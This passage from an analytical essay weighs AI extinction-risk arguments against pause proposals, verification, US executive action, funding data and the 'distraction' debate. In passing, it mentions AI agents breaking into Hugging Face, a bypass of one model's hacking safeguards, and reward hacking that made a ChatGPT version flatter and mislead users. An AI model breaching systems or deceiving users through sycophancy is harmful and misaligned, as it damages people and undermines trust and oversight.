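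Anthropic expects it would pause if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same. It thinks one laboratory could pause immediately, but that this would not be very useful because the main effect would be to put another developer in front. A credible pause would need well-resourced laboratories in several countries to stop under the same conditions, with rules about what triggers the pause, what ends it and who decides. Anthropic conceded most of Mueller's points about defection, writing that training runs are far easier to conceal than missile silos, that their inputs have many other uses, and that whoever secretly continued could take the lead.

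The Internet Governance Project replied on 7 June. It agreed that research on verification might help but thought the real obstacle was getting rival states to commit. The group had useful experience of this, having once promoted a neutral international body to identify the culprits behind cyberattacks and found it easier to work out what the body should do than to win those commitments. Its reply is weaker on the danger itself. The group claimed that most "doomers" had stopped saying AI would wipe people out, which the September warnings soon contradicted.

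OpenAI was also cool towards Anthropic's proposed pause, arguing that democratic governments should decide the pace of AI, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) lists further objections, including that developers replace their models every few months, while a treaty takes years to negotiate. It also notes that Anthropic released two new models five days after its proposal. The releases were consistent with the proposal, because the company had promised to stop only if other developers did.

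In September, after the Hugging Face attack, Amodei used his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* to call for outside evaluators inside AI companies, industry coordination on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. Altman agreed that the frontier needed pacing.

Antitrust law normally forbids competitors from agreeing to hold back a product, whatever their motives, so coordination between companies faces a legal problem that treaties don't. Felstead (2026) warned in June that the law might prevent a coordinated pause. By late October plaintiffs had sued over alleged coordination to "pace" AI, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). A legislature could exempt such agreements or impose the limits itself.

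### What inspectors would have to see

Inspections can make a pause stable even in the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose that honesty is worth 3 points, undetected cheating is worth 5, and a state caught cheating ends up in an open race worth 1. If inspectors have a 50% chance of catching it, cheating brings 0.5 × 5 + 0.5 × 1 = 3 points on average, the same as honesty, so any higher chance of detection deters it. If undetected cheating is worth 50 points, the chance of detection has to exceed about 96%.

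The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 had no inspections, and the Soviet Union, which had helped to negotiate it, then secretly built up an enormous biological weapons programme. Under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987, which Anthropic cites as a precedent, American and Soviet inspectors lived beside each other's missile plants, and by 1991 the two countries had destroyed 2,692 missiles. Mueller is therefore too pessimistic when he assumes that rivals won't open their hardware to inspection, but he is right about enforcement. The United States left the 1987 treaty in 2019 after accusing Russia of deploying a forbidden missile, because nobody could make Russia give it up.

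Hahn adds that arms control limited weapons but not physics research, whereas a pause would have to restrict research itself. Proposals for an AI treaty do include such restrictions. MIRI (2026), a research institute that thinks building superhuman AI with present methods would most likely end in catastrophe, supports an international agreement to prohibit it. In November 2025, its Technical Governance Team published a draft agreement for a coalition that the United States and China would lead. The draft would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and certain kinds of research, and would require monitoring of any group of chips more powerful than sixteen H100s.

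On the earlier assumptions, sixteen H100s would need about five years to reach 10²⁴ operations. The limit is low so that nobody can reach that total unnoticed. But sixteen H100s fit in two servers, and many universities and ordinary companies have more than that. Mueller's warning about worldwide surveillance is fair if it refers to inspectors in thousands of organisations that have no intention of building a superintelligence, but exaggerated if it refers to everyone's phones and laptops. As training becomes more efficient, a treaty would also need lower limits to prevent the same models from being built, so even more people would be monitored.

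### Encryption and the security state

The Internet Governance Project argues in its June reply that the real danger is the militarisation of AI, and that Anthropic's warnings reinforce an American tendency to see AI as a weapon in the competition with China. Scholars of international relations call this kind of process securitisation, in which officials present an issue as a threat to survival and exceptional state measures then seem justified.

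The Project's main historical example is encryption, which the American government classed as a weapon in the 1970s and spent decades trying to keep from civilians. In the early 1990s companies could generally export only products with keys of up to 40 bits, which have at most 2⁴⁰, or about 1.1 trillion, possible values. In 1995 a French researcher, Damien Doligez, found a 40-bit key in eight days by trying values on idle computers. A 128-bit key has 2⁸⁸ times as many possible values, far too many to try.

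The controls didn't keep strong encryption inside the United States. Phil Zimmermann's program PGP spread over the internet after 1991, and his supporters later exported its source code as a printed book, which the rules allowed. Washington dropped most of the limits in 2000, but the damage lasted longer. In 2015 researchers found that many websites still accepted the old weak keys, and that attackers could trick some modern browsers into using them.

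Model weights are files, like encryption software, so the encryption precedent is a strong argument against trying to contain a model once people have copied it. It is a poor guide to controls on chips, which are physical objects and can't be copied like files. Encryption also mainly protects the people who use it, while a model that finds software flaws can help an attacker as easily as a defender.

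There are signs of the militarisation that the Project fears. Anthropic had reportedly placed half a dozen engineers with the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, to work on offensive cyber operations, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*. The state can also act against a company that resists. According to Fudan University, the Defense Secretary named Anthropic a supply-chain risk in February 2026 after it refused to drop its bans on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons.

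### The executive order and its aftermath

Trump was due to sign his order on AI and cybersecurity on 21 May 2026 but postponed the signing because he disliked parts of the order, according to Roll Call's *Executive order sets voluntary cyber reviews for advanced AI* (2026). The text he signed on 2 June, The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, gave agencies 60 days to develop a classified test of models' hacking abilities. The NSA director decides which models count as "covered frontier models". Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) notes that the order gave this decision to an intelligence agency, though it could have gone to a civilian body such as the national standards institute.

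The government also helps choose the trusted partners who get early access to these models. The Internet Governance Project is right that the order brings the security services into the review of new software. On paper, though, the 30-day review is voluntary, and the order expressly gives no authority for mandatory licensing.

Ten days later, the Commerce Department imposed export controls on two Anthropic models, which changed what "voluntary" meant in practice. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls the controls the first known American use of export powers of this kind. The government was worried about a way to bypass one model's safeguards against hacking, but Anthropic considered the problem narrow.

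Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, reports that the department lifted the restrictions after Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, cooperate on procedures for present and future models, and report malicious activity. The department kept the right to reimpose them. According to GovConWire, Anthropic also promised government partners wider access to models before release. A conditional approval that the government can withdraw is very close to a licence, although Congress never voted for one. OpenAI meanwhile limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request, and Altman complained that the process wasn't "optimal".

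Hess (2026), in *White House reportedly approaches final framework for reviewing frontier models*, was still asking at the end of July whether the testing was truly voluntary and which models it covered. A White House official said the framework was finished by its August deadline, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported that the framework was still unpublished on 10 September. Outsiders therefore couldn't tell whether the government was applying the same standard to every company.

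This history supports Mueller's fear of state control but only partly supports his explanation of it. The order is about hacking and doesn't mention extinction or loss of control. Officials acted on a danger that Anthropic's Mythos had already demonstrated, and ordinary security concerns were enough to bring in the NSA. Talk of existential risk may have helped. Sobhan reports that on the day the controls ended, the CIA's director compared the most advanced models to nuclear weapons. But the order would make sense without such talk.

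Washington's next step was lighter, a one-page accord that six companies signed on 29 September. It commits them to internal controls, a team to check the controls, an outside auditor and a supervisory committee of the board. Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that they agreed to form the teams and hire the auditors by the end of 2026. The Cato Institute's *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* supports letting companies choose their auditor without a government licence, and suggests that the Federal Trade Commission could punish broken promises. But an auditor who depends on the client for future work has a reason to be lenient, as credit-rating agencies were before the 2008 financial crisis. Cato also complains that the accord doesn't settle when the government may intervene, which is an important omission after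 June.

### Resilience instead of restriction

Narayanan and Kapoor would put most of the effort into resilience rather than nonproliferation, a distinction they draw in "AI as Normal Technology", an essay that Columbia University's Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025. Nonproliferation limits who can have powerful AI, for example through licences, export controls or a ban on publishing model weights. Resilience means preparing for many people to have it, by making society better at preventing, absorbing and repairing the damage.

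In "AI as Normal Technology", Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that nonproliferation, which limits who can obtain powerful AI models, becomes harder to enforce as knowledge spreads and costs fall. It also makes everyone dependent on a few companies, so a single fault or break-in does more harm. They don't expect much from safeguards inside a model either, because the model usually can't tell whether a persuasive email is for marketing or phishing. Email filters and browser warnings, they argue, are better places to stop phishing. They want governments to hire more technical experts, protect whistleblowers, collect incident reports and fund better defences.

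The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group known for a scenario in which superintelligence arrives within a few years, replied in July 2025 with "AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology". The group argued that people were already adopting AI much faster than they had adopted earlier technologies. It also argued that AI capable of speeding up AI research wouldn't have to wait for hospitals and law firms to adopt it, because the lab that built it would be its first user.

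The Hugging Face attack strengthens this second point. Narayanan and Kapoor expect markets and regulators to punish companies for unsafe products, as they punished Cruise for its driverless taxis. But the prototype behind the attack had no customers who could leave because it was unsafe.

The two sides have since narrowed their differences. In a guide to their essay in September 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor explained that "normal" didn't mean trivial or predictable. That November, they and members of the AI Futures Project published a list of shared views in the magazine *Asterisk*. They agreed that AI would remain a normal technology until someone built a strong form of AGI, and that such a system would not be normal if it arrived soon. They also agreed that companies should be more transparent and that AI should not control critical systems. Both sides wanted governments to watch for a secret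 burst of AI self-improvement inside a company, though they still disagree about how likely such a burst is.

Resilience has a large practical advantage over a pause because it doesn't require rivals to trust each other. A country that repairs its hospitals' software is safer whatever other countries do. But repairs take time, and no society can recover from extinction, so people who think the first serious failure could cause it will not find resilience sufficient.

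The two approaches can also work together, as they did in Project Glasswing. Restricting access to Mythos Preview gave the maintainers of important software a head start on repairs, and Anthropic reports that the model found more than ten thousand serious flaws in the first weeks. Competitors were only months behind, so the head start could not have been long.

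## Does talk of extinction draw attention away from present harms?

Combining resilience with restriction takes money, expert staff and legislators' time, all of which are limited. Many critics of the existential-risk framing think it has already used up too much of these resources. Their "distraction claim" is that attention to extinction leaves less for the harm AI does now, such as biased hiring software, faked sexual images and lost jobs.

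The claim became prominent in 2023. In May, two Oxford scholars argued in the Oxford Internet Institute's *No need to wait for the future* that focusing on imagined long-term risks does a disservice to the people and the planet that AI already affects. They cited an estimate that a medium-sized data centre uses 360,000 gallons of cooling water a day. The best-known version, Nature's editorial *Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today*, appeared in June. It argued that portraying AI as an all-powerful machine makes nations compete for it, which brings technology firms investment and weakens the case for regulating them. It added that this portrayal also lets a homogeneous group of executives and technologists dominate the conversation.

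AlgorithmWatch, a European group that investigates automated decisions, published a more careful version of this argument two years later. In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025) take long-term risks seriously and accept that work on present and future harms could in theory inform each other. They think this stops happening once people rank the two by expected value, because the vast number of future lives at stake then outweighs any violation of human rights today.

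That follows for anyone who applies the arithmetic strictly, but it doesn't show that anyone with a budget does. The distraction claim is about what happens in practice, and it has at least four parts, each of which needs its own evidence:

- Members of the public worry less about present harms after hearing about extinction.
- The media cover present harms less.
- Money and researchers move away from them.
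- Legislators neglect them.

### An experiment with 10,800 people

Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested the first part directly in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. They ran three online survey experiments between February and June 2024, recruiting 3,000 Americans for the first, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons for the second, and 4,800 Americans for the third. Nobody took part in more than one experiment.

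The two political scientists divided the participants into four groups. One read five headlines, each with a few opening lines, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. A second group read about immediate harms, a third read about benefits, and a control group read nothing. They had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that the texts would differ in topic but not in tone.

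Participants then rated outcomes in up to three ways: whether AI would cause or be capable of causing them ("capability"), how likely they were within ten years, and how much they would matter if they happened. The table shows how the extinction headlines changed these ratings.

| What participants rated | Study | Scale | Change in points | Adjusted P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability, existential harm | 1 | 1–5 | +0.28 | 0.00 |
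| Capability, existential harm | 3 | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| Capability, existential harm | 3 | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| Capability, immediate harm | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | 0.00 |
| Capability, immediate harm | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Capability, immediate harm | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood, immediate harm | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood, immediate harm | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
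| Impact, immediate harm | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact, immediate harm | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The P value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the headlines had no effect. Researchers usually look for a value below 0.05. Hoes and Gilardi adjusted it because they were testing many hypotheses (they had registered 69 in advance).

The extinction headlines made people think AI was more capable of causing catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. Six of the seven ratings of immediate harm went up and one went down, though only one of the increases was statistically significant after the adjustment.

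The exception is the fall of 0.42 points in Study 2. Its adjusted P value is only just above 0.05, which is a weak reason to dismiss it. A stronger reason for doubt is that Study 3 found no similar fall. The effect there and its unadjusted P value of 0.45 imply a margin of error of about 0.29 points either way, which puts the true effect between −0.18 and +0.40. But Study 3 did not repeat Study 2 exactly. It had no British participants, and its participants rated every statement, whereas those in Study 2 rated one of each kind.

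Participants in Study 3 also thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to cause them, regardless of which headlines they had read. They rated the impact of the two kinds of harm about equally.

The title of Hoes and Gilardi's study is firmer than its results, which are mixed. In the text, they conclude only that they found no consistent evidence of distraction. Hoes similarly told the University of Zurich's news service that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present problems. Some readers have overstated the finding. A blog post, *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes*, cites the study as proof that the claim of distraction "simply is not true".

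Participants also didn't have to choose between the two kinds of harm when rating them, since they could give both a nine. Hoes and Gilardi collected rankings and offered people a petition to sign, which come closer to a real trade-off, but their published test of the distraction claim uses only the ratings. The experiment also showed participants five headlines in one sitting, which poorly approximates three years of news.

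### From readers to institutions

Talk of extinction can draw attention away from present harms even if nobody becomes less worried about them. If a parliamentary committee has ten days for hearings on AI and spends four on loss of control, it has six left for everything else, including biased software. Newspaper front pages and foundations' annual budgets are limited in the same way. But institutions can also grow, and alarm about extinction might persuade a parliament to pay for a staff of AI experts, who could then examine hiring software as well. Individual readers' feelings don't show which of these happens.

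The 2023 Bletchley summit had limited time to divide between existential risk and present harms. Three of its four round tables on risk dealt with subjects related to existential risk, and the other covered democracy, human rights and fairness together. The British organisers explained that national governments and existing international processes were better placed to handle present harms. That is a reasonable way to plan a summit, and it distracts from present harms only if nobody else addresses them.

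Media coverage is where there is the least evidence that talk of extinction draws attention away from present harms. Hoes and Gilardi cite Roe and Perkins's study of British headlines as evidence that alarmist coverage often takes up existential themes. This shows that such stories are common, but they may have replaced stories on unrelated subjects rather than stories about harms such as bias.

When Swoboda and colleagues examine the distraction claim in their philosophical analysis, they rely on a 2023 review of the evidence by Grunewald, which includes two indirect measures of public attention. Several prominent critics of AI companies, including Meredith Whittaker and Emily Bender, gained Twitter followers faster after the extinction warnings of spring 2023 than before, perhaps because journalists covering the warnings sought opposing views. In Grunewald's model of Google searches, an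 increase of one standard deviation in searches about existential risk was associated with a fall of 0.3 standard deviations in searches about copyright and a rise of 0.3 in searches for the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI. Most of the other effects were too small to distinguish from zero.

Grunewald admits that this is weak evidence. The model assumes that nothing outside it affected both kinds of search, but news events often do. The warnings of September 2026 would make a better test because they reached far more people than those of 2023, but nobody appears to have published a comparison of coverage before and after them.

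### The argument premise by premise

Swoboda and colleagues reconstruct the distraction claim as an argument with two premises. The first is that talk of existential risk has four effects: it increases hype and investment, lets executives dominate policy debates while they advocate self-regulation, lets companies steer discussion towards the future, and leads politicians to concentrate on AI that doesn't exist yet. The second is that these effects distract from present harms. Swoboda and colleagues ask whether each effect is real, whether talk of extinction caused it, and whether it would distract anyone.

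Funding for generative AI rose nearly eightfold in a year, to $25.2 billion in 2023. Swoboda and colleagues think ChatGPT explains this rise better than talk of extinction does, since it attracted investors and alarmed people at the same time. They also say that more investment could pay for work on both present harms and extinction risk. But they overlook that the founders of OpenAI and Anthropic gave fear of unsafe AI as a reason for starting their companies, so that fear at least helped create two of the largest recipients of the money.

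Swoboda and colleagues reply that many academics, politicians and philanthropists signed the 2023 statement alongside executives. They add that business leaders already had plenty of influence over policy in other fields, such as tobacco and energy, where companies generally used it to play risks down. They accept that executives who lobby for self-regulation can distract from present harms, but attribute this to ordinary commercial interest.

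The critics' evidence on how companies steer discussion is weaker. In February 2024, Google's chief executive said that biased and historically inaccurate images from its Gemini model were "unacceptable", and the company took the feature offline. Whistleblowers accused OpenAI of using restrictive agreements to stop employees from warning regulators. Both cases show companies dealing with present problems, but a company can do that and still prefer to talk publicly about the distant future.

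For politicians, the main example is Gavin Newsom, the governor of California, who in 2024 signed several bills on deepfakes and vetoed one on catastrophic risks from the largest models. The example is now dated, because a year later he signed SB 53, which deals with those risks. But within weeks he also signed a law on companion chatbots, after reports of suicides among teenagers who had confided in chatbots. California's legislators had passed both bills in one session, so they were able to address catastrophic risks and present harms together.

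Swoboda and colleagues reject the second premise because attention isn't always a fixed quantity. They concede some trade-offs. For example, people who worry about present harms may want developers to remove biased and toxic text from the training data, but this would achieve nothing on some models of existential risk.

They conclude that the distraction claim is largely unsupported, which seems right for the argument as they reconstruct it. But ruling out four ways that talk of extinction could distract people doesn't prove that there is no fifth. They also hold the critics to a stricter standard than themselves. They want proof that talk of extinction caused the harmful effects, yet they count steady or growing interest in AI ethics as evidence against distraction. ChatGPT could also have caused that growth, and interest might have grown faster still without the talk of extinction.

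### Where the money went

In AlgorithmWatch's paper, Loi and colleagues say the foundation Open Philanthropy has directed $336 million to AI safety research focused on alignment, the largest number in the paper. They mention grants that OpenAI has offered since 2023 in the same sentence, so a reader could easily take the $336 million for recent spending.

The figure comes from *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation*, a post on the web forum LessWrong, and covers everything the foundation had given to AI safety since 2017, about 12% of its $2.8 billion in donations. Its AI safety grants in 2023 totaled about $46 million. The post excludes spending on fairness, privacy, disinformation and jobs by design, so it can't show whether existential risk gets more than its share of funding.

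The 12% figure fits poorly with AlgorithmWatch's philosophical argument. Loi and colleagues accuse effective altruism of letting extinction override everything else, but Open Philanthropy, which grew out of that movement, gave most of its money to other causes, including global health and farm animal welfare. If its donors had not worried about AI, some of the $336 million might have gone to malaria prevention, and possibly none to research on biased software.

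A later update to *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation* estimates that the main funders together gave $111 million to AI safety in 2024. This estimate is rough, since a reader's earlier table had projected $189 million for the same year, and the later figure leaves out research inside the AI companies. Still, $111 million is less than half a percent of what investors put into generative AI in 2023, so that investment is a far larger potential source of money for addressing present harms than AI safety funding is.

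Funding for work on present harms didn't collapse either. In 2021 the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League $570,000 over five years, or $114,000 a year. In August 2023, at the height of the argument, it gave $1.33 million over three years, or about $443,000 a year. That November, ten American foundations pledged more than $200 million for such work, without saying over how long. But foundations decide on grants months in advance, and these had backed the field for years. A young researcher choosing between the two subjects may respond very differently to talk of extinction.

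Loi and colleagues claim that existential risk takes up a substantial part of alignment funding, which leaves less for immediate dangers such as emotional manipulation by chatbots. Their evidence is job advertisements that Anthropic and OpenAI had posted in August 2025. Vacancies show where a company wants to grow, but not how much it spends or what it would have done with the money instead.

### What legislators did

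President Biden's executive order of October 2023, issued five months after the extinction statement, covered bias, fraud, privacy and job losses as well as safety tests for powerful models. In the second half of that year, members of Congress also introduced bills on deepfakes, workers' rights and election interference. Introducing a bill takes little effort, and most of these did not pass, but bills on catastrophic risk fared no better. The main federal law on AI harms to pass since then is the Take It Down Act of May 2025, which makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-generated ones.

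Governments lost interest in extinction in 2025, which allows a crude test of whether fear of it had been crowding out attention to present harms. If it had, that attention should have recovered. In Washington it fell instead. When Trump revoked Biden's order, he removed the provisions on bias along with the safety tests, and put economic competition with China ahead of both. A change of president affects many things at once, so this single case is only suggestive, but it fits the view that the two groups of campaigners had a common opponent.

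Mueller makes the related complaint that the idea of AGI diverts policymakers. That claim is harder to test this way, because he also thinks many of the rules on present harms target the wrong thing.

### How unlikely is unlikely enough?

Even complete measurements of attention would not show whether talk of extinction is a distraction, because that also depends on whether the risk is real. A fire crew that leaves a flooded cellar for a burning house takes attention away from the cellar, but it has not been distracted. Alex Hanna and Emily Bender, who made the distraction claim in Scientific American, also called all-powerful rogue machines a "fantasy", and their distraction claim depends heavily on that judgment.

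The philosopher Huw Price, who co-founded a centre for the study of existential risk at Cambridge, thinks critics set the standard of proof in the wrong place. Nature's editors had contrasted "fearmongering narratives" about existential risk with serious discussion of actual risks. In *Big bang, low bar* (Price, 2024), which grew out of *Nature and the Machines* (Price and Connelly, 2023), Price replied that the more disastrous a failure would be, the more improbable it must be before anyone can safely ignore it. He found their contrast close to reckless, because the editors had assembled no body of expertise that could justify so much confidence.

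His main example is the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded in 1986 after managers overruled engineers who had warned about its seals in cold weather. NASA's management claimed to aim for a risk of disaster of 1 in 100,000 per launch, while its engineers put the actual risk nearer 1 in 100. Seven people died. For a technology that might kill eight billion, Price suggests a standard at least as strict as that of commercial aviation:

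100,000 flights a day × 365 ≈ 36.5 million flights a year, with about three serious accidents, or roughly 1 in 10 million.

At a 1 in 10 million probability of extinction, the expected number of deaths is 8 billion ÷ 10 million = 800. Price calls the probability very crude. It is also a risk per flight, and he doesn't mention that AI has no obvious equivalent of a flight. If each new model carried a risk of 1 in 10 million and companies released 100 a year, the annual risk would be about 1 in 100,000.

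The obvious objection is that if such tiny probabilities count, anyone can stop anything by inventing a large enough disaster, a problem philosophers call Pascal's mugging. Price answers that the probabilities claimed for AI are far from tiny. In one survey that Hoes and Gilardi mention, the median machine-learning researcher gave a 5% chance to outcomes such as human extinction, which is 500,000 times Price's threshold.

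Loi and colleagues object that such numbers are personal judgments about something that has never happened. They are right, but even if the researchers had overestimated the danger a thousandfold, it would still be 500 times too large to ignore. Price adds that the shuttle engineers had no large statistical trials either. But they had damaged seals from earlier flights, which is better evidence than anyone has about superintelligence.

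Price's reply works well against the demand to stop talking about existential risk, but it doesn't establish how many resources that risk should get. Many dangers meet the low bar for deserving some attention, including the race for military AI that Nature's editors warned about in the same editorial. Present harms meet it automatically because they are already happening.

### When present harms make catastrophe more likely

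Present harms can lead to existential ones, though the distraction claim treats the two as rivals. Loi and colleagues describe how human rights violations could weaken democracy, weaker democracies could fail to cooperate, and the world could then be unable to deal with threats to its existence. They consider this route to collapse about as plausible as misalignment, and suspect that people who favour neat probability estimates neglect it because it is hard to model.

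They admit that the suspicion needs empirical research, and the chain needs it too. If each of the chain's three steps had a 20% chance of following from the one before, the chance of all three happening would be 0.8%. That would be a low probability for a forecast, but under Price's principle it would still be far too high to ignore.

Brauner and Chan argued in *AI Poses Doomsday Risks*, an August 2023 article for TIME, that work on AI's current problems could help to prevent extinction. For example, the reward hacking behind the flattering version of ChatGPT that OpenAI withdrew in 2025 misled users, and people worried about misalignment want to understand that kind of flaw. A law that makes companies report such failures serves both them and people concerned with present harms. A limit on the size of training runs doesn't serve both groups, since small models can also discriminate.

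### Who counts as a safety expert

Some philosophers worry more about who gets to take part in AI safety than about the total amount of attention. Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, start from the idea that AI safety is research aimed at preventing or reducing harm from AI systems. Most people in the field would agree with that definition, but in practice they often reserve the name for work on catastrophic risks from future systems and treat work on bias, privacy or misinformation as marginal.

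Which research counts as AI safety affects who gets funding, whose papers researchers read, and whom governments invite as experts. A ministry that wants advice on AI safety may never hear from somebody who has spent ten years studying discrimination by software. Amba Kak, who directs the AI Now Institute, told Nature's editors that letters from industry leaders were "drawing boundaries around who counts as an expert". Harding and Kirk-Giannini want political discussions of AI safety to include researchers who study present harms as well as those who study extinction risk, and they want every proposal to be judged by how much harm it would prevent.

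When the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025, it said the institute would focus on the most serious risks, and not on bias or freedom of speech. This is probably the clearest case of an institution openly setting aside one kind of harm to concentrate on another. However, the government stressed weapons, cyberattacks and crimes such as fraud and child abuse, most of which are also present harms, and did not give extinction as its reason.

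A broad definition also has a drawback. Somebody who can measure bias in a hiring program may know nothing about viruses, and an institute that covers everything may do none of it well. That is a reason to have several specialised bodies, as long as governments consult more than one of them about "safety".

### What nobody has tested

Researchers have tested the claim in a controlled experiment only as it applies to public concern, and the results counted against it. The evidence on legislation consists of examples, most of which also count against the claim. To test the claim properly, researchers would have to count hearing days, enacted laws and enforcement budgets for each kind of harm over several years, and compare countries where fear of extinction rose sharply with countries where it didn't.

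Whether talk of extinction draws money and media coverage away from present harms remains largely an open question. To test the claim about money, researchers would need to combine grants for work on extinction risk and on present harms in one database, and find out what donors and researchers would otherwise have chosen. The autumn of 2026 is an unusually good period for testing the claim about media coverage, because the warnings came suddenly and newspapers keep archives. If stories about biased or abusive AI fell sharply that September and stayed low for months, the critics would have their first solid evidence.

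## Who gains influence when extinction is the main concern?

A government that starts to worry about extinction needs advice. In 2023 the obvious people to ask were company executives and a fairly small circle of researchers, many of whom shared donors and a philosophy. Critics who think this gave power to the wrong people can be right even if the focus on extinction took no attention away from present harms.

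### A critique from inside the field

Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp worked at existential-risk centres in Oxford and Cambridge when they wrote the best-known version of this criticism. Cremer and Kemp (2021), in *Democratising Risk*, call the study of global catastrophe vital. They object to the "techno-utopian approach", their name for three beliefs that run through the field's founding texts:

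- **Transhumanism:** it would be good for people to move beyond present human biology, for example to far longer lives or digital minds.
- **Total utilitarianism:** the best outcome is the one with the most well-being in total, so adding happy people improves the world.
- **Strong longtermism:** in at least some decisions, the effects on the far future should settle what people do now.

Not every scholar in the field holds all three, but these beliefs affect what counts as a catastrophe. In his later paper, Bostrom defined existential catastrophe to include any future in which humanity never reaches "technological maturity", roughly the highest feasible level of productivity and control over nature. On that definition, people who lived in peace and equality for another billion years without much new technology would have suffered one, just like people who died out in a nuclear war.

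Cremer and Kemp doubt that many people would agree with utilitarian or transhumanist views. They cite a survey in which 23.6% of philosophers were consequentialists, a group that includes utilitarians, and a 2007 survey of 760 members of a transhumanist association, 90% of whom were men. This is thin evidence about the public, as they partly admit, because nobody had surveyed a wider population about transhumanism.

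In his 2020 book *The Precipice*, the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord tried to avoid choosing between values by proposing that humanity first make itself safe and then take its time deciding what kind of future it wants. Cremer and Kemp reply that nobody can identify the threats to humanity's potential without first deciding what that potential is. This is less of a problem for extinction, which almost everyone wants to avoid, but it is a serious problem for a policy such as slowing AI down, which one person sees as a sensible precaution and another as the loss of a better future.

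They also find the field's methods weak. One of Bostrom's calculations gives a 1% chance to a future with 10⁵⁴ people, and then cuts existential risk by a billionth of a billionth of one percentage point. On the figures that Cremer and Kemp quote, the benefit is

0.01 × 10⁵⁴ × 10⁻²⁰ = 10³² lives.

Bostrom's own total is 10²⁰ lives (a hundred billion times a billion), a trillion times smaller. His conclusion is the same with either figure, so his method offers very little guidance.

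Critics also object to the method of going through a list of hazards and asking whether each could kill everyone. Climate scientists also consider who is exposed to a hazard, how vulnerable they are and how people respond. This approach makes the July break-in at Hugging Face easier to understand. OpenAI's agents were the hazard, but the damage also depended on poor isolation and on staff who didn't act on early warnings.

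Cremer and Kemp complained that scholars who ranked AI as the greatest danger still recommended research into safe AGI and hardly considered stopping AGI development. This criticism has dated, because many people who fear extinction have demanded a stop since 2023.

### When the response does the damage

Cremer and Kemp's main political argument is that a response to existential risk can itself be catastrophic. They point out that the US Congress passed the Patriot Act, with its wide powers of surveillance and detention, 45 days after the attacks of September 2001. They also cite a study of natural disasters in which more people died where governments had used more emergency powers, even after the researchers allowed for the size and severity of the disaster. That result may partly reflect differences between disasters that the researchers couldn't measure.

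Nuclear weapons are the critics' best example, because the danger was real and the response still did harm. The United States gave the president alone the authority to launch a nuclear attack, and built a system of military secrecy that did little to stop the weapons from spreading.

Cremer and Kemp find a similar readiness for extreme measures in Bostrom's 2019 paper on the "vulnerable world". Bostrom imagined every citizen wearing a "freedom tag" with cameras and microphones, while officials watched for anyone building a weapon that could destroy civilisation. He presented this as a response to a hypothetical technology. They reply that he published it in a policy journal with a box of policy implications, and that the people most able to build such weapons often run the surveillance.

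American policy in 2026 moved somewhat in the direction critics feared. The June executive order gave the NSA a role, and on 4 October Gizmodo reported that Trump had chosen the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, to head a new "Super Intelligence Force". Securitisation of this kind gives unelected officials the power to make decisions. But the June order had more to do with fear of hacking than fear of extinction.

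### The reforms and the field's answer

Cremer and Kemp propose separating the science of catastrophe from the ethics of the far future, so that a researcher could estimate whether a pandemic might kill everyone without taking a view on digital minds. They want scholars to state their moral assumptions openly, borrow methods from disaster research, and recruit people with different backgrounds and beliefs. They also want assemblies of ordinary citizens to examine the field's policy recommendations before governments adopt them.

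Cremer and Kemp support their proposal for assemblies with a model by Lu Hong and Scott Page, which suggests that a diverse group can solve problems better than a group of the best individuals. The mathematician Abigail Thompson argued in 2014 that the theorem behind the model was trivial and had no bearing on real groups. A stronger argument for assemblies is that ordinary people would bear the risk and should therefore have a say in whether to take it. In *Democratising Risk*, a book chapter based on their earlier text, Cremer and Kemp (2024) add that the techno-utopian approach suits elites who are contributing to the danger.

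The first answers came on the web forum of effective altruism, the movement behind much of the field's funding. In a post there, *Democratising Risk—or how EA deals with critics*, Cremer (2021) wrote that senior scholars had tried to stop the paper because they feared it would offend donors, and that she didn't know whether this fear was justified. William MacAskill, one of the movement's founders, offered to help fund detailed criticism, and another commenter wrote that whoever had given such warnings did not speak for Open Philanthropy.

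These replies were generous, but if a few donors fund most of a field, young researchers will worry about offending them whatever the donors promise. One commenter stayed anonymous for this reason. Less than a year later, the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, whose founder had become one of the movement's largest donors, collapsed in a fraud, and researchers lost grants they had been counting on.

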